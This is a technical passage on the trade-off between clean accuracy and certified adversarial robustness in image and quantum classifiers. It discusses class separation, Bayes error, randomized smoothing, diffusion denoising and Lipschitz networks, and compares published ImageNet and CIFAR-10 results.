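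The result depends on using the l-infinity distance. Changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each has an l2 length of 6, whereas moving the strong feature by 1 reaches its decision boundary. The classifier that averages the weak features has a typical l2 radius of 3, and it classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly with a radius of at least 1. It is therefore more accurate than the strong feature and more robust in l2.

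### Whether image classes are too close together

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real images resemble such examples. They measured the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table compares the smallest such distance with the radii that robustness tests commonly use. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

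| Images | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

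If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r by returning the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. After a perturbation shorter than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The distance from the input to each class changes by no more than the input moves, so the classifier has a Lipschitz certificate. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They point out that the weak-feature task differs because its bell curves overlap and its attack is at least as large as the distance between their means.

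The measurements alone do not establish this conclusion, because samples from the weak-feature task would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two inputs from different classes are typically more than 4 apart in l-infinity, because some feature almost always differs by that much. That distance is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06, yet no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust on new inputs. The measured distances show that a perfect robust classifier exists for the images in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove one exists for the whole distribution the images come from, but they expect images of different classes to be close only rarely. The weak-feature task shows that a sample can contain no such close pairs even when the distribution does.

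### Overlapping classes

Some inputs are ambiguous, such as a blurry photograph that may show the back of a cat or of a dog, so even the best possible classifier makes errors. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) studies how this error limits robustness. A classifier that is robustly right about an input is also right about a randomly perturbed copy within the radius, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs. Random perturbation mixes the classes, so the Bayes error can only grow. For one artificial dataset with two features, it grew from 5.39% to 9.66% at an l-infinity radius of 0.15, which limits robust accuracy to 90.34%.

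Zhang and Sun also propose a stricter limit that adds inputs near the decision boundary of the blurred classes to the error count. For CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, it gives a maximum certified accuracy of 67.49%. This number is not a proven upper bound, for two reasons. It relies on probability densities, which are very hard to estimate for images with 3,072 values from a few thousand images per class. The formula can also overstate the unavoidable error, because a different classifier may have no boundary near those inputs.

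For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a line of length 20, with class B in a central stripe of width 1.2 and class A everywhere else. At radius 1, the formula counts every input within 1 of the stripe's edges as an error, which is 3.2/20, or 16% of the inputs. A classifier that always returns A has a robust error of only 6%. The standard CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at this radius, with another 6.58% of images undecided. If a quarter of the undecided images are robust, the network's robust accuracy exceeds the supposed ceiling.

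In reply to the separation argument, Zhang and Sun point out that photographs lose information and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. This is good evidence that labels can be uncertain, but it doesn't show how much the uncertainty grows within a given radius.

Overlap between classes also limits robust accuracy, but it doesn't always create a trade-off with clean accuracy. Suppose two classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centers 2 apart. If both are equally common, the boundary halfway between the centers is best for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy at any radius below 1. Choosing the best boundary for a larger radius within that range therefore leaves clean accuracy at 84%. If class A makes up 80% of the inputs, there is a trade-off because the best boundaries for clean and robust accuracy differ. The best boundary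 for clean accuracy gives 88.8% clean accuracy and 79.2% robust accuracy at radius 0.5. The best boundary for robust accuracy at that radius is further from class A, past the center of class B, and gives 86.3% clean and 81.4% robust accuracy.

The limit is less strict for *probabilistic* robustness, which requires the prediction to stay the same under most perturbations within the radius, not all. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that the unavoidable error for probabilistic robustness is at least that for full robustness at a much smaller radius.

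### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

Yang and colleagues argue that current training methods cause the trade-off. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all training images, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images, its accuracy under attack was only 44%, and its clean accuracy was about ten points below that of an ordinary network. The network could therefore fit the training images both accurately and robustly, but its accuracy and robustness did not generalize.

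This gap alone does not settle the cause, because a large enough network could also memorize a robust classification of the weak-feature samples. In a second, more convincing experiment, Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training to improve generalization. For a TRADES network on SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both went up, at least part of the earlier loss of accuracy came from the training method.

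*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which works with Lipschitz-bounded networks, also attributes the difficulty to the problem of learning robust classifiers that generalize well. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit disappeared and then became a loss. If a shortage of data were the only problem, more data should have helped the robust networks catch up. The result supports the view that ordinary networks gain some of their accuracy from features that are not robust.

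### How smoothing shrinks decision regions

Smoothing can make even a perfect base classifier less accurate. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that if a class occupies a bounded region, strong enough noise shrinks that region. For example, more of the area around a point near the edge of a disk lies outside the disk than inside, so most noisy copies of an input just inside the edge land outside.

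Let class A occupy a disk of radius 1 in the plane, with class B everywhere else. A noisy copy of the center stays inside with probability

p_A = 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)).

The table shows how the disk shrinks and what the smoothing formula certifies at the center.

| Noise σ | Radius of the disk that the smoothed classifier assigns to A | Certified radius at the center |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
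| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 and above | none | none |

At σ = 0.5, class A has lost about a quarter of its area. Less noise would be better here, but with 100,000 noisy copies, sampling caps the certified radius at 3.81σ, which is 0.38 at σ = 0.1. Certifying larger radii therefore requires more noise, which eventually reduces both accuracy and radius.

The effect gets stronger with dimension because the length of the noise grows with √d. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that a ball-shaped decision region of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it would disappear at σ = 0.018. Real decision regions can be much larger, but all images with pixel values from 0 to 1 fit into a ball of radius √d/2. If a class's region lies within that ball, no input in the class can receive a certificate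 once σ exceeds 0.707. Smoothing with σ = 1 can therefore work only if the base classifier also recognizes noisy images far outside the valid pixel range.

Training on noisy images extends the regions in this way, but not equally for all classes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained and smoothed with σ = 0.12 recognized 67% of cats and 92% of cars. At σ = 1, it recognized 22% of cats and 68% of ships, its best class. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies per image narrowed such gaps slightly, and training on 50 mostly widened them. Unlike other regions, a half-space does not shrink, because smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged.

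A Lipschitz certificate doesn't require such a change. For any two-class decision boundary, the score can be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues call a network built on this principle a signed distance classifier. Its score changes by at most 1 per unit of l2 distance, and its certificate equals the exact robust radius. Certification then doesn't reduce accuracy, although training still has to find a network with this score and a good boundary.

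### Two quantum states

For quantum classifiers, the simplest case has no trade-off at all. Let each of two equally common classes consist of one pure state, with an angle φ between the two arrows that represent them. As in the earlier example with a single feature on one qubit, the best decision boundary lies halfway between the classes and gives

p_A = (1 + sin φ)/2,

which is the highest average that any measurement of a single copy can reach. By the fidelity formula of Weber and colleagues, this p_A guarantees the prediction for all states within an angle of φ/2. No classifier could guarantee more around both class states, because the state halfway between them is at an angle of φ/2 from each and can belong to only one class.

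| Angle φ between the classes | p_A | Certified angle | Certified infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.587 | 5° | 0.008 |
| 30° | 0.750 | 15° | 0.067 |
| 60° | 0.933 | 30° | 0.250 |
| 90° | 1 | 45° | 0.500 |

Confidence and radius increase together, and with enough shots the classifier identifies both states correctly at every angle in the table. Only the distance between the classes limits the radius. Liu similarly concludes that when an attack turns the states of one class into those of the other, its success depends on how far apart the classes are, not on the classifier.

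When one class is more common, the measurement with the highest single-shot accuracy gives that class a larger certified angle and the other a smaller one. The two angles always add up to φ. For example, if φ is 30° and class A makes up 60% of the inputs, this measurement raises single-shot accuracy from 75% to 76.5%, but it changes the certified angles from 15° for each class to 24.5° for A and 5.5° for B.

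With mixed states, the certified radius can be smaller than the actual one. Suppose class A is the state |0⟩ and class B is the coin-toss state, at a trace distance of 0.5. A classifier measures the qubit, returns A with probability ⅔ if the outcome is 0, and returns B in all other cases. It then classifies each state correctly with probability ⅔, and the Hölder bound certifies a radius of 0.17 in trace distance. The nearest state at which the two classes tie is 0.25 away from both class states, again half the distance between them.

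A quantum classifier that measures one copy at a time may be unable to separate classes that contain several states, even if the states of one class are far from those of the other. Let class A consist of |0⟩ and |1⟩, and class B of the states at θ = 90° and θ = 270° on the Bloch sphere. Every state of one class is at an angle of 45° from every state of the other. But the average of each class is the maximally mixed state, so any measurement gives outcome A with the same average probability for both classes. The probability of outcome A therefore cannot exceed ½ for both states of A while staying below ½ for both states of B. For images, by contrast, sufficient distance between classes guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists. A joint measurement of two copies can separate these quantum classes, identifying the correct one with probability 0.75.

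Liu also extends the weak-feature example to qubits, with one strongly informative qubit and many weak ones. Suppose 10,000 weak qubits in pure states have an average score of 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. An attacker who rotates each qubit separately must turn each one by at least 0.06 radians on the Bloch sphere to reverse this average. Each rotation is tiny, but the fidelity between the original and altered states of all 10,000 qubits is only about 0.0001. An attacker who can prepare entangled states needs to change the joint state much less. Adding a small component in which every weak qubit points to the wrong class brings the average to zero at an infidelity of about 0.03, whereas a strong qubit with a score of 1 withstands an infidelity of up to 0.5.

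## How radius and clean accuracy have traded off in practice since 2019

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off between certified radius and clean accuracy on ImageNet by training and smoothing a separate network at each of three noise levels. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 67%, and certified accuracy was 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 57%, and certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1. At σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3. Later methods have raised both clean and certified accuracy, but a classifier built for a large radius still has lower clean accuracy than the same design built for a small one.

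### The noise level as a dial

Each of these networks also has a certified accuracy at other radii. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give the figures for ImageNet networks trained on noisy images in the same way:

| Noise σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
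| 0.5 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 26.0% | 19.4% | 12.2% |

The zeros occur because sampling caps the certified radius at 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for the first network and 1.90 for the second. At any radius both networks can certify, the one with less noise has higher certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy is also higher. More noise therefore helps only when the user needs a radius that less noise cannot certify. In theory, strong noise lowers accuracy because it shrinks the regions of input space that belong to each class.

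In their original summary, Cohen and colleagues attribute a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 to the network with σ = 0.5. This must be a mistake, because that network cannot certify a radius that large. The figure belongs to the network with σ = 1, so the corresponding clean accuracy is 44%, not 57%.

Summaries that list the best result at each radius can also be too favorable, because they combine several networks. The best figures above, 49% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2, come from different networks. The first network has 0% at radius 2, and the second has 38% at radius 0.5.

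A radius of 1 is easier to certify on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, the same training method certifies 37.2% of ImageNet photographs at this radius but only 23.7% of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten. Cohen and colleagues point out that large images tolerate more noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks a photograph from 224 to 56 pixels per side and reduces σ from 0.5 to 0.125.

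### Training on attacks, and a misleading score

SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines noise with adversarial training. It averages the network's class probabilities over several noisy copies of a training image and looks for a small change to the image that lowers the average for the correct class. It then trains the network on noisy copies of the changed image. At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 from 37.2% to 43.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 57.2% to 53.6%. Adversarial training also lowered the clean accuracy of the letter classifier on quantum hardware.

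Researchers judged many later training methods by a single number, the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers from leading conferences that adapted the network and claimed the best results. Seven based that claim on this average, without achieving higher certified accuracy at every radius.

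The average radius has a serious flaw, because it can rank a useless classifier above a good one. Suppose two classes are equally common and σ = 1. The first classifier always returns the same class, so it is right about half of the images. The second returns the correct class for 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version is always right. With 100 noisy copies per image, the second classifier has the higher average radius, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 copies, the first is ahead by 0.913 to 0.909, and with 100,000 copies it reaches 1.90 while the second stays below 1.3.

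This happens because the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) grows steeply as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Raising p_A from 0.3 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the image still has no certificate.

Sun and colleagues designed a training method that deliberately favors easy images, to find out how much of the reported progress came from them. The method drops hard images after a warm-up period and shows images with large radii more often. It also searches for noise that makes the network misclassify images it usually gets right. The table compares this method on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with ordinary training on noise and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the largest average radius.

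| Training | Average radius | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images favored | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method that ignores hard images has the highest average certified radius and the lowest clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real, but the average doesn't show which images lose accuracy in exchange. In their example, a face recognition system could score well while never learning to recognize some people. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p_A over the test images.

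### Removing the noise before classifying

Networks trained on noisy images have to learn both to handle noise and to recognize objects. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, separates these tasks by placing a denoising network before an ordinary classifier. The proof stays the same because the two networks together count as a base classifier. With a denoiser trained for the purpose, however, certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at radius 0.5.

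Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by removing noise of many different strengths from training images. During training, such a model receives

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where x is an image, the noise has standard deviation 1, and α sets the strength. Dividing by √α gives an ordinary noisy image with σ² = (1 − α)/α. To denoise an image with noise σ, one therefore chooses α = 1/(1 + σ²), multiplies the image by √α and passes it to the model. The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles σ on its scale. The usual σ = 0.5 becomes 1, so α is 0.5.

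A diffusion model generates an image in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues denoised images in only one step, which left them blurry but mostly faithful. Repeated steps gave sharper images but tended to add false details, sometimes those of a different object. A more advanced procedure that adds no fresh randomness avoided much of this. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

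Carlini and colleagues found that a denoiser trained on many noise levels worked better than one trained on a single level. On CIFAR-10 with noise at σ = 0.5, a classifier recognized 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by one trained on the full range of noise.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, and trained neither further. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 82.8% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, which are 16 and 22 points above the 2019 figures. The trade-off still remained. Smoothing lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from 88.6% by 6 points at σ = 0.25, 12 at σ = 0.5 and 29 at σ = 1. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, barely above the 12% of 2019 and below SmoothAdv's 20%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very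 strong noise even a single denoising step adds content from the wrong class.

Part of the improvement comes from extra data, because the classifier had trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet. Results on CIFAR-10 help separate the effect of the extra data from that of the denoiser. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on denoised images reached 85.9% clean accuracy and 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. One with extra data reached 91.2% and 65.5%, while the best earlier method without extra data reached 76.8% and 60.4%. The denoiser therefore improved both accuracies even without extra data, and the extra data raised clean accuracy more than certified accuracy.

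In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adjusted the random noise added to each training image to make the classifier fail after denoising, then trained the classifier on the denoised image. On ImageNet at radius 1, certified accuracy was 64%, compared with 59% for a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images. But they certified only 100 images, so the difference is five images.

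Another successor, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), returns to differential privacy, the source of the first smoothing certificates. It treats the steps of a diffusion model as a sequence of private computations. Each step can then adapt to the image, and the certificate is calculated from the total privacy loss across the steps. The paper reports that this can improve both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

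### A separate noise level for each image

Choosing σ separately for each image can make the certificate false, because the smoothing formula assumes that a perturbed input gets the same noise as the original. The reason to vary σ is that some images tolerate more noise than others, so a single value seems wasteful. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the base classifier returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. Suppose a system uses σ = 3 at the input 3 and σ = 0.25 at the input 0. At 3, class A gets 90% of the votes, and the formula certifies a radius of 3.9, which includes 0. But at 0, 98.5% of the noisy copies stay inside the interval, so the system returns B and the certificate is false.

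*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample of this kind for a published method. One way to repair such methods is to store the certified ball around each input and give the same class to every later input that falls inside it, but the answer to a query then depends on earlier queries.

Sun, Mao and Vechev found a more practical solution in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). They prove that if σ is constant within a distance R_σ of an input, the prediction is robust up to the smaller of R_σ and the usual radius. Within R_σ, the system behaves like an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ, so the usual certificate applies there even if σ changes further away.

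A second smoothed network chooses σ from a short list, and its certificate gives R_σ, the radius within which that choice stays the same. If the choice of σ is certified to radius 0.8 and the classification to 1.1, the overall certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.8. Each certificate has at most a 0.0005 probability of failing, so the total failure probability is at most 0.001. On CIFAR-10, the second network increased the time per image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

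On ImageNet, the dual system did not beat a well-chosen fixed noise level at any radius tested. With σ = 0.5 for every image, clean accuracy was 74.4%, and certified accuracy was 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The dual system, whose classifier had received further training, reached 74.0% clean accuracy and 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% certified accuracy at the same radii. At radius 2, its certified accuracy was 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.

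The advantage is that one system covers the whole range, whereas the classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2 and the one with σ = 1 has only 56.0% clean accuracy. The paper's headline ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% are relative improvements over an earlier method with variable noise, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points.

### Lipschitz networks with billions of parameters

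Lipschitz networks give certificates without sampling, but for years their accuracy on ImageNet was poor. LiResNet, a 2023 design, had 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. *LipNeXt* raised these figures to 41.0% and 22.4% in January 2026, using 2 billion parameters and no extra data.

The network consists of blocks that process a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. A block has three steps, none of which can increase the distance between two inputs:

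1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell the positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position in each direction, and multiplies by the transposed matrix.
3. It multiplies the channels by another orthogonal matrix, adds a constant to each and takes the absolute value of some of them.

The shifts replace convolutions, which image networks normally use to combine neighboring positions. *LipNeXt* proves that a convolution of a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. Averaging two neighbors, for instance, doesn't preserve distances, because it turns a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros. A shift preserves distances exactly only if the values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.

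The training method makes this size affordable. Earlier designs often computed an orthogonal matrix from free parameters, for example with the Cayley transform, each time the network ran during training. *LipNeXt* stores the orthogonal matrix W itself and updates it by a small rotation,

W ← W · exp(A),

where the transpose of A is −A. Because the steps are small, I + A + A²/2 is usually a good approximation of exp(A). In two dimensions, a rotation by 0.01 radians then stretches vectors by only about one part in a billion. Such errors accumulate over many steps, so after each pass through the training data, the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

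Larger networks raised both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet. In a test with 400 of the 1,000 classes, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the larger network overfitted the training images. A network of 512 million parameters, trained with additional images from a diffusion model, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at that radius.

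In this case, the target radius used in training controls the tradeoff. With a target of 0.14, the ImageNet network with 2 billion parameters had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. Raising the target to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. At the smaller radius, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained with extra synthetic images, had reached 52.3% clean and 40.7% certified accuracy, so the increase in size mainly improved clean accuracy.

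Chiron and colleagues control the trade-off through the Lipschitz constant L. Rescaling a trained network does not change its certified radii, but L matters during training because the usual loss pushes margins toward a fixed size. A given margin corresponds to a radius 32 times smaller at L = 32 than at L = 1, so the network can reach a low loss with less robustness. Their method adjusts L until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. This is a principled way to choose a point on the trade-off curve, but a user who needs a particular radius may want a different point.

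### The results side by side

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent, on ImageNet at four l2 radii. All the smoothing methods except Dual Randomized Smoothing use different noise levels at different radii.

| Method | Guarantee | Extra data | Classes | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Probabilistic | No | 1,000 | 67 / 49 | 57 / 37 | 44 / 19 | 44 / 12 |
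| SmoothAdv | Probabilistic | No | 1,000 | 65 / 56 | 54 / 43 | 40 / 27 | 40 / 20 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Probabilistic | Yes | 1,000 | 83 / 71 | 77 / 54 | 60 / 30 | 60 / 13 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Probabilistic | Not stated | 1,000 | 79 / 74 | 79 / 64 | 68 / 40 | 68 / 29 |
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | Probabilistic | Yes | 1,000 | 74 / 61 | 74 / 48 | 74 / 17 | – |
| LiResNet | Deterministic | No | 1,000 | – | 19 / 14 | – | – |
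| *LipNeXt*, 2 billion parameters | Deterministic | No | 1,000 | – | 41 / 22 | – | – |
| *LipNeXt*, 1 billion parameters | Deterministic | No | 400 | – | 52 / 30 | – | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy at every radius, but with 100 test images the standard error is 4 to 5 percentage points. Their lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 is therefore too small to be strong evidence that their method is better. The 2026 work on smoothing described earlier was mostly aimed at reducing the computation that certificates require, not at raising these accuracies.

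The deterministic guarantee comes with lower accuracy. At radius 1, the smoothed network of 2019 is about 15 points better than the largest *LipNeXt* model in both clean and certified accuracy. Smoothing is also ahead at radius 0.14. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so a smoothed network with 49% at radius 0.5 has at least 49% at 0.14, where *LipNeXt* has 41.2%. However, *LipNeXt* certifies an image in one pass, whereas smoothing needs thousands.

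Calling a certificate "deterministic" also assumes exact arithmetic. *LipNeXt* trains with 16-bit numbers, which have only two or three significant digits, and a strict certificate would have to account for rounding when the network runs. Murray showed how to do this by bounding the rounding error over the whole ball around an input. On the networks tested, this method took milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate with a known counterexample.

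### How much accuracy the proof costs

To test how far robustness extends beyond the certified radius, Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed ImageNet classifier (σ = 0.25). They found adversarial examples for 17% of the certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice that radius. For about half of the certified images, the certified radius is at least half the true radius. For the others, either the true radius is more than twice the certified radius or the attack was too weak.

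Requiring a network to be easy to certify can also reduce its accuracy. Even if all undecided images were robust, the standard CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition would have a robust accuracy of 36.8% at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no certificate, kept 44% accuracy under attack at nearly the same radius.

The difference in clean accuracy is much larger. The certified network reaches 57%, almost 40 points below the 95% of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues used, whereas adversarial training lowered the other network's clean accuracy by only about ten points. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ in design and a stronger attack could still lower the 44%. At a radius of 2/255, the competition's standard network had 83.5% clean accuracy, so most of the loss appears only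 when the proof has to cover larger perturbations.
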